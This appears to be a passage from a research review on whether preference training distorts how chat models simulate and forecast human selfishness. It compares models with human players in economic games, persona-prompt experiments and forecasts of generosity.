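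If this narrowing spread to simulated people, a correct average could hide it. If a hundred simulated participants each give 30%, their mean is right, but none of them keeps all the money the way some real participants do.

### Why the formula does not settle the dispute

The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and Korbak and colleagues recommend reading it that way. On this reading, fine-tuning is conditioning on evidence about which answers are good, not on the evidence about who is speaking that persona selection requires.

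In the invented game, suppose the starting model's answers come from two equally likely characters: a miser who always gives nothing, and a sharer who gives half with probability 0.8 and everything with probability 0.2. Together they produce the original probabilities of 0.5 for giving nothing, 0.4 for half and 0.1 for everything. Training can reach the tuned probabilities of 0.27, 0.58 and 0.15 just by lowering the probability that the miser is speaking from 0.5 to 0.27, without changing how either character behaves.

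Now suppose there is only one character, an ordinary person who gives nothing half the time. Training has to make this person more generous to reach the same tuned probabilities. The formula gives identical numbers in both cases, but a character's behaviour changes only in the second. Training a real network could combine the two, or it could leave the ordinary person unchanged and create a separate, kinder assistant.

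A second gap is between the prompts used in training and all other prompts. The formula holds for one prompt at a time, and the training objective averages over the training prompts. If none of them calls for a forecast of how much strangers give, the objective doesn't constrain that forecast, so 30% and 44% would both be consistent with perfect training. The KL penalty doesn't constrain the forecast either, because training computes the penalty on the same prompts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the related point that the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is a claim about how a model generalizes, not about how much reward it gets.

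Theory is of limited help here. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the error from training on a finite sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. Training on the assistant's answers may well not cover the features relevant to a forecast about strangers.

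### How far training spreads in practice

Experiments suggest that the same training target can spread more or less widely depending on which weights change, a detail the formula leaves out. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to adopt personas, including an unsafe one, on questions about one topic and then testing them on other topics. In some runs, training could change only three neighbouring layers. For a given increase in unsafe behaviour on the trained topic, unsafe behaviour on other topics rose more when those layers were early in the network than when they were late. These experiments measured spread between topics, but spread between characters might follow a different pattern.

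*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to the question because it tests whether a trait passes from one kind of character to another. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a chat model, on 8,000 short stories about people. Half the stories had a helpful adviser and half had a dismissive one. When told not to do something, the helpful advisers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the assistant showed the helpful advisers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive advisers' habit about 10% of the time. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive advisers' habit became the more common one.

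These results don't fit either view well in its simplest form. The stories contained no AI and gave no direct evidence about who the assistant is, yet the assistant's behaviour changed. *Story Imprinting* concludes that this complicates the persona selection model, especially since a sudden interest in bees is unlikely to belong to any character from pretraining. But the habits also spread unevenly, mostly to characters who resembled the ones in the stories.

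Preferences can spread, as verbal habits do. In another set of stories, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets while only the character's body language hinted at pleasure or reluctance. After training on the stories that hinted at pleasure, the assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 16% after stories that hinted at reluctance. The change also carried over to puzzles, which none of the stories were about. A preference for certain tasks is more like generosity than a remark about bees is, so this result makes it more plausible that generosity could spread too.

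This evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on artificial stories, and it concerns traits passing from human characters to the assistant. The dispute is about the opposite direction, from an assistant trained with rewards to simulated people. If resemblance matters in the same way in that direction, preference training would make polite, helpful characters more generous and barely affect misers. In the invented game, the forecast for people in general would then fall between 30% and 44%, depending on how closely the model's idea of an ordinary person resembles its assistant.

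The distortion could also vary between social groups. In another experiment with GPT-4.1, *Story Imprinting* gave some advisers objects, such as cups, from elite universities and gave others the same objects from less prestigious ones. The assistant adopted the habit of the elite-university advisers in 49.6% of conversations and that of the other advisers in 21.7%. A simulated Yale graduate might therefore pick up more of the assistant's generosity than a simulated Wichita State graduate, though these experiments didn't test that.

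### What each view predicts

Three kinds of test could distinguish the two views, but the assistant's own choice cannot. The predictions below are for the two extremes and use the numbers from the invented game.

| What the tuned model has to produce | Only the assistant changed | The change spread fully |
|---|---|---|
| Its own choice | Average gift of 44% | Average gift of 44% |
| Choices in character, for personas that match the population | Average of 30%, with 50% giving nothing | Average of 44%, with 27% giving nothing |
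| A forecast of what people give | 30% | 44% |
| The results table of a laboratory report, outside any chat | 30% | 44% |

Persona prompts are a less clear test than the table suggests. A model told to be a miser might simulate a miser directly, or it might simulate the assistant playing one. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant persona can play-act as another character, and they distinguish actors who portray a role faithfully from those who distort it. If the miser gives away two dollars, a kind assistant could be playing the role badly while the network's representation of misers is unchanged. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models worse at portraying villains, as the shared-weights view predicts, but bad acting by the assistant would produce the same result. A persona prompt that brings back realistic selfishness is more informative, because it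 shows that the change has not spread fully to every character.

Forecasts also normally come from the assistant, and Marks and colleagues include beliefs among the traits that post-training refines. A forecast of 44% is therefore possible on either view, because it could be only the assistant's optimistic opinion, but a forecast of 30% would be hard to explain if the tilt had spread fully.

Text outside the chat format is the most direct test of the three, because the assistant is not supposed to be writing it. Marks and colleagues say that tuned models usually write much like base models there, with exceptions such as the coin flip. One of their explanations is "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits become more likely in everything the network writes, or perhaps in every character. Once persona selection allows for leakage, the two views differ only in how much they expect,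 and with enough leakage both would predict 44% in the results table. Li, Shi and colleagues found that tuned models predict ordinary text less accurately, but a model can get worse at prediction without expecting people to be kinder. Their finding would support the shared-weights view only if the models overestimated people's generosity.

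## Whether persona prompts make chat models realistically selfish

Judging a persona prompt requires knowing how the same chat model behaves without one. With no persona, most chat models give away half the money in the dictator game, but they are less consistently generous in other games.

### Choices with no role assigned

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight chat models play the dictator game, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Llama. They wrote ten neutral wordings of the instructions and ran each up to ten times. Most of the models tended to split the money evenly, whereas people give about 28% on average. When Grok, Gemini and Llama departed from an even split, they often gave away most of the money. A small Qwen 2.5 model was the exception and kept more for itself than the others.

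Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an even split whatever the wording, amount or currency. Gemini gave far more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", and its gifts grew with the amount at stake, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums. Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but the long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models much more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini.

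*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with human players in several games, collecting 100 answers for each decision. In the dictator game, GPT-4o gave away exactly half every time, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 also gave more than people did. In a public goods game, where contributing costs the player but benefits the group, DeepSeek contributed more than people did and Qwen less.

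In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder, who can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. As responder, GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs, while people generally demanded more. This result is hard to classify because both a very forgiving player and a player who cared only about money would accept the dollar.

The choices of the models Wang and colleagues tested also varied less than people's. The standard deviation, averaged over the games on a common scale, was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. A small Llama 3.1 model came close to the human figure, at 0.218. Offering 21 fixed options instead of letting the model name any amount significantly changed the average choice in 11 of 20 comparisons.

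More recent models seem to be generous mainly when the question is a simple one about dividing things up. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open models two kinds of task. One was a set of fifteen one-off choice tasks, most of them adapted from tests that economists use to measure people's preferences. The other was a set of three games lasting up to five rounds, in which the model and a partner had to contribute to a common good, avert a shared loss or manage a shared resource. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to the partner's money. Leaving out their terms for inequality and environmental effects, the formula is

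value of an outcome = (1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money

A player with *a* = 0 cares only about their own money, and a player with *a* = 0.5 cares equally about both players' money. Suppose a token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, and returns 0.6 to the player and 0.8 to the partner if contributed. Contributing is then worthwhile if 0.6(1 − *a*) + 0.8*a* is greater than 1 − *a*, which is true when *a* is above one third, so a player with *a* = 0.5 would contribute every token and one with *a* = 0 would contribute none.

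With no persona, all three models had an *a* of about 0.5 in the one-off tasks and close to 0 in every game. The risk of retaliation doesn't explain the difference, because the models still favoured their own payoffs in the last round, when the partner could no longer respond. The result shows that an even split in a dictator game is a poor guide to what a model will do when its interests conflict with a partner's over several rounds. It doesn't show that the models were more selfish than human players would have been, because Abels and colleagues didn't compare them with people. They also presented each game in only one wording, and Einwiller and colleagues' results suggest that another wording could change the numbers.

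### Telling a model to be selfish

Chat models could follow instructions to be selfish as early as 2023. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) tested three versions of GPT-3.5 from that year. Phelps and Russell wrote several descriptions for each attitude so that the results would not depend on one wording. One selfish role was "a shrewd businessperson who excels at identifying opportunities for personal profit", and one altruistic role was a selfless philanthropist. The control prompts described a helpful assistant or a participant in a psychology experiment, or gave no role. The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as capitalization and the partner's pronoun.

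The roles clearly changed the models' behaviour in the dictator game, where the average cooperation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.05 for the selfish roles, 0.18 for the controls and 0.44 for the altruistic roles. The control score is well below the even split that later models favour, perhaps partly because the instructions told every player that the object was to earn money for themselves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the selfish roles still cooperated in 41% of rounds, against 56% for the controls. The models may still have been playing selfishly, because cooperating can earn a player more when the partner cooperates in return.

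Phelps and Russell had no selfish people to compare their selfish roles with, but Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) did, in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*. In their trust game, a sender and a receiver each start with 12 points. The sender passes on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the experimenter triples them, and the receiver decides how many of the points they now hold to send back. A purely self-interested receiver in a single round would return nothing.

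Between November 2023 and January 2024, Ou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) play with no persona, then as selfish players and as unselfish ones. The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment, who had also played a dictator game with 50 units of money. The researchers classed women who had given less than 5 units as selfish and those who had given 15 or more as unselfish, with about 30% of the participants in each group. The table shows the results for single-round games. Some percentages were calculated from the relative differences that the researchers report.

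| Player | Sent, selfish | Sent, unselfish | Returned, selfish | Returned, unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 66% | 18% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% | 7% | 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% | 0% | 38% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% | 17% | 37% |

The selfish and unselfish people returned almost the same share. ChatGPT-4 returned 7% as a selfish player and 50% as an unselfish one, and Claude's two roles were nearly as far apart, so both models exaggerated the difference. As selfish players, they also trusted less and repaid less than people who had kept nearly everything in a dictator game, which is the opposite of a prosocial skew. Bard matched the selfish people much more closely, but as an unselfish receiver it returned far more than the unselfish people did.

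The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because nobody told the women to be selfish, and someone who gives a stranger nothing may still feel obliged to repay trust. But a model would have to know this to portray such a person accurately. The chatbots also played 30 single-round games against themselves in each reply, so their choices were not independent. Claude's selfish sender was erratic too, passing on 20% in the single-round game, 66% at the start of a six-round game and 18% when a die roll could end the game early.

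### Greedy players who settle for less

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 ultimatum games with six models. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, and tried all nine pairings with several styles of reasoning. The players had $10 to divide and up to five rounds to reach a deal. In each round the proposer chose a strategy, such as "very greedy" or "generous", and made an offer.

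The models usually picked a strategy that suited their role. Greedy proposers opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, and selfless ones opened with a generous strategy in 740 of 899. These counts come from a corrected version of October 2026, as the original analysis included combinations of role and strategy that never occurred. But the greedy proposers settled for 60 to 64% of the money on average, while the researchers expected a greedy person to take at least 70%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for cooperation may limit how greedily the models act, though they acknowledge that they tested no base models and cannot rule out other causes.

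The shortfall is weak evidence that some kindness remained. The researchers derived the 70% figure as a rule of thumb from the literature on ultimatum games and did not measure greedy people themselves. The figure also refers to the proposer's opening demand, whereas the 60 to 64% is the share the proposer kept after bargaining. The opening demands were also below 70%, but a greedy proposer has a selfish reason to demand less, because an offer that is too low may leave both players with nothing.

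Models playing selfless roles also fell short of their target. If training had made every character kinder, selfless roles should have been easy to play fully. A pull towards an even split would better explain both shortfalls, and most models choose an even split in the dictator game when they have no role.

### Egoists and villains in fiction

In an economic game, a selfish choice is often a single number. Writing a selfish character's part is harder, and *Too Good to be Bad* tests this with the Moral RolePlay benchmark. Its test set has 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*; flawed but good characters; egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm; and villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon.

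A chat model receives a character's profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor, and continues the scene. A language model acting as judge then looks for places where the performance doesn't fit the character's traits, and rates the severity of each one from 1 to 5. The score is

5 − 0.5 × (sum of severities) − 0.1 × (highest severity) + 0.15 × (turns of dialogue)

The average score across models was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, where individual models' scores fell by 0.24 to 0.65 points. The average fell only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. The models seem to have a specific difficulty with portraying self-interest, the trait that the economic games are meant to measure.

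However, the decline is small under this formula. One extra inconsistency of the mildest kind lowers the score by at least 0.5 points, so the 0.43-point drop for egoists is equivalent to less than one such inconsistency per character. Shorter scenes for egoists might also account for part of the drop, because the formula gives a bonus for dialogue, and a character who speaks three fewer turns loses 0.45 points.

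The scores for individual traits are also less clear than the overall pattern. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones, and "selfish" had a penalty of 3.44 among egoists. But "loyal" had nearly the same penalty among the moral paragons, 3.43, and safety training is unlikely to make loyalty difficult to portray.

Some characters were too openly hostile and not cunning enough, rather than too kind. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she insulted the king and he threatened her. GLM-4.6, which scored best on villains, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and veiled provocations. *Too Good to be Bad* suggests that safety training may discourage deception more than it discourages aggression. That is possible, but cunning characters may also just be harder to write,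 since their words have to differ from their intentions.

Testing base models could help separate these explanations. If a base model also wrote egoists less well than heroes, much of the gap would come from the difficulty of the task. *Too Good to be Bad* compares only chat models, so its claim that safety training is the cause remains a hypothesis. The judge is also a language model, so if post-training has distorted how models represent selfish people, the judge may share that distortion.

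### Obeying a word and knowing how people behave

Persona prompts can succeed in three ways, each requiring more knowledge about people than the last. A prompt can make the model's choices more selfish. A set of personas can reproduce the spread of choices in a population, such as how many people keep everything and how many split evenly. And a persona based on a particular person can predict what that person did.

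A persona prompt that shifts a model's answers in the right direction may still fail to reproduce the spread of human answers or predict what each individual does. For example, a model that gives nothing whenever the prompt contains the word "selfish" has shifted in the right direction, but it may not match the share of people who give nothing. Even if the answers from a hundred personas matched the human spread exactly, shuffling them among the personas would leave the spread unchanged and make the predictions for individuals no better than chance.

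Most of the evidence from games concerns whether persona prompts move a model's choices in the intended direction, and they clearly do. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 profiles that told their three models how much to care about their own money, other people's money, inequality and the environment. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's money averaged 0.05 for profiles that should have given it no weight and 0.93 for profiles that should have cared only about it. The selfish profiles would not have worked so well if preference training had made every character in these models generous regardless of the prompt.

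But a model can work out the selfish move without knowing anything about selfish people. In the dictator game, the player keeps whatever they don't give away, so a player who puts their own interests first gives nothing. Giving nothing when told to be selfish therefore shows that the model can still act selfishly after post-training, but not that it knows how common selfishness is or how people who are selfish in one situation behave in another.

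Personality prompts provide an example of the difference. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) described players with adjectives for a trait such as agreeableness, on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". One of its tests was the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks (fake ones, in the original). In a human study it cites, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks, perhaps because they found it harder to defy the experimenter.

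The models did the opposite. With no personality prompt, GPT-4o refused to continue after about 29 steps on average. When told to be very disagreeable, it lasted 34 steps, and when told to be very agreeable, it stopped after fewer than 6. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 changed in the same direction, but less. Zakazov and colleagues observe that the models seemed to treat agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the person was. The models also reversed the human pattern in the ultimatum game, where people who are more open to experience accept more unfair offers, but models told to be more open rejected more of them. Each human pattern rests on a single cited study, but the models apparently responded to how favourable the trait words sounded rather than using knowledge of how such people act.

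### Matching the spread of human choices

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, came closer to simulating a real population. They built personas from 1,000 participants in an American survey that had measured 21 aspects of each person's economic behaviour, including altruism, trust, patience and attitudes to risk. Each persona also included the participant's age, gender, country and score on a short reasoning test. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro played a single-round ultimatum game as these 1,000 people, dividing 100 coins.

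The researchers compared the simulated choices with human ones using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the simulated choices would have to change for their distribution to match the human one. Suppose half of a group gives nothing and the other half gives $6, while a model always gives $3. The averages are equal, but every simulated choice would have to change by $3, so the distance is $3.

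The personas brought the models closer to human behaviour more when they played responders than when they played proposers. With all 21 measures, the distance from human behaviour fell by 69% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude as responders, but by only 18% and 13% as proposers. Gemini did better with six selected measures, which reduced the distance by 64% for responders and 33% for proposers. Without personas, all three models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. With personas, they rejected more unfair offers, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people.

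Kitadai and colleagues attribute the gap between the roles to the reasoning each requires. A responder only has to evaluate an offer, and measures such as a dislike of inequality are directly relevant to that. A proposer has to predict what the responder will accept, which none of the 21 measures captures very well. The personas also moved the proposers' offers in different directions. Claude's most common offer without a persona was 50 coins, and with personas more of its offers fell below 50. GPT-4o's most common offer rose from around 40 towards 50. Gemini had offered 40 almost every time, but with personas its offers clustered tightly around 50.

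Part of the improvement may have come from variety alone. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so a model with no persona would give nearly the same answer a thousand times. Any thousand different descriptions might have spread the answers out. Assigning the traits to people at random would have tested this, but the experiment compared only prompts with no traits, six traits and all 21. It also couldn't test predictions about individuals, because the traits and the ultimatum game results came from different people.

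Reproducing a population also requires simulating moderately selfish people, and Abels and colleagues' models were least accurate when instructed to have moderate preferences. The models could tell strong and weak priorities apart, but often blurred moderate ones. In the games, profiles meant to give material payoffs one third of the total weight gave them 0.47 on average, and profiles meant to give them half gave them 0.48. On a scale where −1 means actively seeking inequality and 0 means indifference to it, profiles with a target of −0.5 averaged −0.27. These averages combine profiles that differed in other ways, and they depend on the researchers' formula for how choices reflect preferences. But they suggest that a prompt asking for a moderately selfish person may not produce one, even when the same model follows "care only about yourself" almost perfectly.

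### Describing a person without naming the trait

A prompt that includes the word "selfish" or a score for altruism already contains much of the answer. A more informative test would be to describe a person in other terms and see whether the model simulates realistic selfishness. There is less evidence of this kind, and most of it concerns older models.

Ou and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play the trust game as 53 personas, each with a name, gender, address and other personal details. The personas sent a median of 70% of their money in a single-round game, about as much as ChatGPT-4 sent when Ou and colleagues told it to be unselfish. With no persona, ChatGPT-4 sent roughly half, as people did. Asking for ordinary people seems to have produced unusually trusting ones. This looks like the prosocial skew that the word "selfish"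 had eliminated, but the two experiments used different prompts, and the 53 people were fictional, so there are no real choices to compare theirs with.

Wang and colleagues assigned their four models an age, a gender, an education level, an ethnicity or an occupation. Occupations changed the models' choices significantly in 48% of comparisons, and the other characteristics did so in 26%. Responders' choices in the ultimatum game were the most sensitive to personas, and contributions to the public goods game were the least sensitive. These figures measure only whether a persona changed the answer, so a model that relied on stereotypes about mathematicians would score as high as one that accurately simulated their behavior.

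The strictest test uses descriptions of real people whose choices are on record. Binz and colleagues ran this test with their mock interviews and found that the personas did not help to predict individuals' choices. Facts such as age and education may be too weakly related to how somebody plays a game, in which case they would barely improve the predictions of even a perfect model of human behaviour.

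A person's behavior in another game should be more revealing, and Ou and colleagues' human data would allow a test of this. A researcher could tell a chat model that someone gave a stranger 3 units out of 50, without calling that person selfish, and ask it to play the receiver in a trust game as that person. The women who gave this little returned 18% on average. A model that relied only on the idea of a selfish person would probably return almost nothing, as Claude did, and one that made everyone kind would return too much.

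## Whether chat models expect people to be kinder than they are

A persona prompt tests both a chat model's acting ability and its knowledge of people. Asking the model to predict what other people will do tests that knowledge more directly. The human standard for this task is fairly high. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes earlier research in which people overestimated how often they would act generously but predicted other people's generosity quite accurately, partly because they considered how people usually behave.

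### GPT-4 and a thousand dictators

The most detailed forecasts of generosity come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Capraro and colleagues collected the instructions for 108 dictator-game experiments from 38 articles and 12 countries. Ninety-four were standard games, eight also let dictators take money from the stranger, and six were the all-or-nothing games that differed only in a verb.

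For each experiment, GPT-4 estimated how many people out of 1,000 would make each choice. The researchers deleted each conversation before starting the next, so earlier answers could not affect later ones. They also tried Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, but both often misunderstood the question or kept repeating the same mistakes.

In the standard games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% of the money on average, but real participants gave 30.6%. Its forecast was too high in 74 of the 94 experiments. The table compares predicted and actual choices in the 41 experiments for which the researchers had the full distribution. The last row covers the choices not counted in the other three.

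| Gift | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted peaks at giving nothing, half and everything, but it got their sizes wrong. It predicted too few equal splitters, and its forecast for the group that gives everything away was two and a half times too high. These errors don't look like a simple bias towards fairness. If GPT-4 had attributed to people the same preference for even splits that most chat models show in their own choices, it would have predicted too many equal splitters.

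The shortage of equal splitters may partly come from how the researchers coded the answers. They recorded a frequency for every step of 10%, and when GPT-4 gave one number for a range, they spread it evenly across the steps in that range. In the paper's example, GPT-4 predicted that 350 people in 1,000 would split the money equally, so the recorded frequency should have been 0.35, but the paper prints 0.05. It also lists 13 frequencies for 11 possible gifts, and they add up to 0.75 instead of 1.

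This may be only a printing error, but the same mistake in the data would have produced this kind of shortage. If coded correctly, the answer in the example implies an average gift of 37.5%, while the appendix lists GPT-4's forecast for that experiment as 43.2%. The example might come from a separate run, though the paper doesn't say so.

Spreading a range evenly also flattens peaks, so it can undercount people who give exactly half, as real players often do. For a Finnish experiment with 16 euros, GPT-4 predicted that 250 people in 1,000 would give between 5 and 9 euros, and described some of them as giving about half. After the conversion, only 6.25% of the population gave half. However, only 11 of the 108 answers were this hard to convert, and the results were similar without them.

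Another figure suggests that GPT-4 predicts too few equal splitters in only some of the experiments. Across all the standard games, the paper appears to put GPT-4's predicted share of equal splitters at 23.6%, much closer to the actual share. That is still not an overestimate, so the argument against a simple fairness bias holds. But it leaves little reason to think that GPT-4's predictions understate how fair people are.

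The evidence that GPT-4 overestimates generosity is stronger, because the six all-or-nothing games have no ranges to convert and the researchers asked for each of these forecasts eight times. Averaged over the six games, GPT-4 predicted that about 39% of people would make the altruistic choice, and only about 14% did. In the games that allowed taking, it correctly predicted that fewer people would give, but it expected an average gift of 17.6%. The real dictators took more than they gave, so their average gift was −16.7%.

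Unfamiliarity with the experiments doesn't explain the error either. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, and 69 of the standard games came from studies that were online before then. It predicted that people would give an average of 39.9% in these games, but they gave 29.2%. Capraro and colleagues also found no significant difference in GPT-4's accuracy between students and other participants, or between English-speaking countries and the rest.

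The six largest overestimates in the standard games all come from one article, which tested seven wordings that the appendix labels as social norms, with phrases such as "the right thing" and "approved". These wordings barely changed what people gave, which was 23 to 31%, compared with 29% in the control version. But they raised GPT-4's forecasts from 41% to between 56% and 80%. Without these seven wordings, the average gap between forecast and behaviour would shrink from about 12 percentage points to about 9.

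Training on approval could plausibly cause an error like this. Capraro and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may be the cause, but they did not test a version of GPT-4 without it.

### What newer models predict

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), a revised version of the study, used 106 sets of instructions and added GPT-4o. Both models underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. The 2024 draft also listed aversion to inequality among the things GPT-4 underestimates, but the revised abstract does not.

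The closest evidence for current models comes from *BehaviorBench*, a broader test in which Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models with records of people who had played economic games on MobLab, an online platform. They obtained a population's choices from most of the models in two ways, by asking repeatedly for one person's choice and pooling the answers, or by asking once for the whole distribution.

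The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and human choices in nine games, with each game's choices rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Random variation between samples of people would produce a distance of about 2.

| Model | One person at a time | Whole distribution at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
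| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2 | 10.5 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

The chat models came much closer to the human data when they described the whole population than when they produced individual choices. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed the opposite pattern. It was better than most at producing individual choices and much worse at describing their distribution.

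In the dictator game, all nine commercial models had exactly the same distance, 25.8, when they answered for one person at a time. They probably all gave the same answer every time, most likely an even split. A model can apparently repeat one answer for every simulated person and still describe reasonably well how much people vary. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that, by default, only four of ten leading models consistently gave more than people.

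This supports a recommendation from Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, to ask a model to predict people's behavior as an expert instead of playing a part. They warn that a model tuned to be friendly may simulate people as unrealistically agreeable or prosocial.

But a Wasserstein distance doesn't measure the direction of an error, so a forecast that is six points too generous for everyone has the same distance as one that is six points too selfish. Two of the nine games, a guessing contest and a test of risk-taking, don't involve generosity. Huang and colleagues' results show that current models can forecast choices in games fairly well, but not whether the remaining errors lean towards kindness as GPT-4's did.

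A model can also misjudge how generous people are and still predict what makes them more or less generous. Anthis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects across 70 experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. A treatment effect is the difference between two groups, so a forecast that is 12 points too high for both groups still gets the difference right. But the error can differ between groups. For the social norm wordings, GPT-4 predicted large differences from the control version that did not occur.

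### Expecting people to be too rational

A forecast can also idealize people by assuming that they reason better than they do. In the guessing contest that Huang and colleagues used, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick 50 on average, the best choice is about 33. But if they all work this out and pick 33, the best choice is 22, and so on. Perfect reasoners who expected everyone else to reason perfectly would all choose 0, but most real players stop after a step or two.

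When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra simulated players one at a time in the first round, both had a distance of 35.5 from the human choices. A model that picks 0 for every player has a distance equal to the average human choice, which is usually in the thirties in such experiments. These two models therefore probably simulated people as perfect reasoners, who would pick 0. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to the human choices, with distances of about 19.

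Overrating opponents can also make a player lose the game. Huang and colleagues had the models try to win the contest against recorded human players, using the results of earlier rounds. GPT-5.4 won 8% of its sessions and GPT-5.6 Terra won 11%. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, won 17%, which tied for the best result. Llama 3.3 doesn't reason at length either, but it won only 6%, so too much reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

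Models have also erred in the opposite direction. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player requests between 11 and 20 points and gets 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the opponent's. Language models almost always requested 19 or 20. The median person requested 17, which takes more steps of reasoning about the other player.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated players, not explicit forecasts, but it is still a reason not to treat every idealized answer as skewed toward kindness. In the dictator game, a perfectly rational player who wants only money gives nothing, so a model that predicted this of everyone would underestimate how much people give.

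### Reporting a friend's crime

Outside economic games, what people approve of and what they do can point in different directions, which makes it easier to see which of the two a forecast follows. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses a whistleblower's dilemma. Someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The model then answers one of three questions with yes or no and gives a reason:

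- Is it right to report it?
- Do people report it?
- Do you report it?

The crimes have four levels of severity. Assault, for instance, ranges from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital. With several wordings of each case, there are 432 prompts per question and 1,296 in all. The study gave them to six chat models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

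On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting the crime was right or whether they would report it themselves, but only about half the time when asked whether people would report it. For all three questions, they answered yes more often when the crime was serious and less often when the culprit was close to the witness. Closeness to the culprit affected the answers about people much more than the other answers.

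In one case, the witness's best friend is burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right because friendship shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. When asked whether people do report the friend, it said no, explaining that loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend may override the impulse to report. Across the models, words about loyalty made up a larger share of the reasons in answers about people than in the other two kinds of answer.

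These results favour the view that preference training changes the assistant's own choices more than its knowledge of other people. The models' own decisions matched their moral judgments, but their answers about other people followed a different pattern. If training had replaced information about what people do with information about what raters approve of, those answers should also have moved close to the moral judgments. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o similarly cooperated far more often than it expected other players to.

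Decisions and moral judgments may also match because a chat model doesn't witness burglaries and so treats "Do you report it?" as a request for advice. That question would then be nearly the same as the moral one, and the answers would agree whatever training had done to the assistant's character.

The accuracy of the answers about people is also unclear. A yes rate of 50% doesn't mean that the models predicted that half of all witnesses would report the crime. A model that predicted that 55% of people would report a stranger and 45% would report a friend could answer yes to every question about strangers and no to every question about friends. Its yes rates would then be 100% and 0%, which exaggerates the 10-point difference between its predictions.

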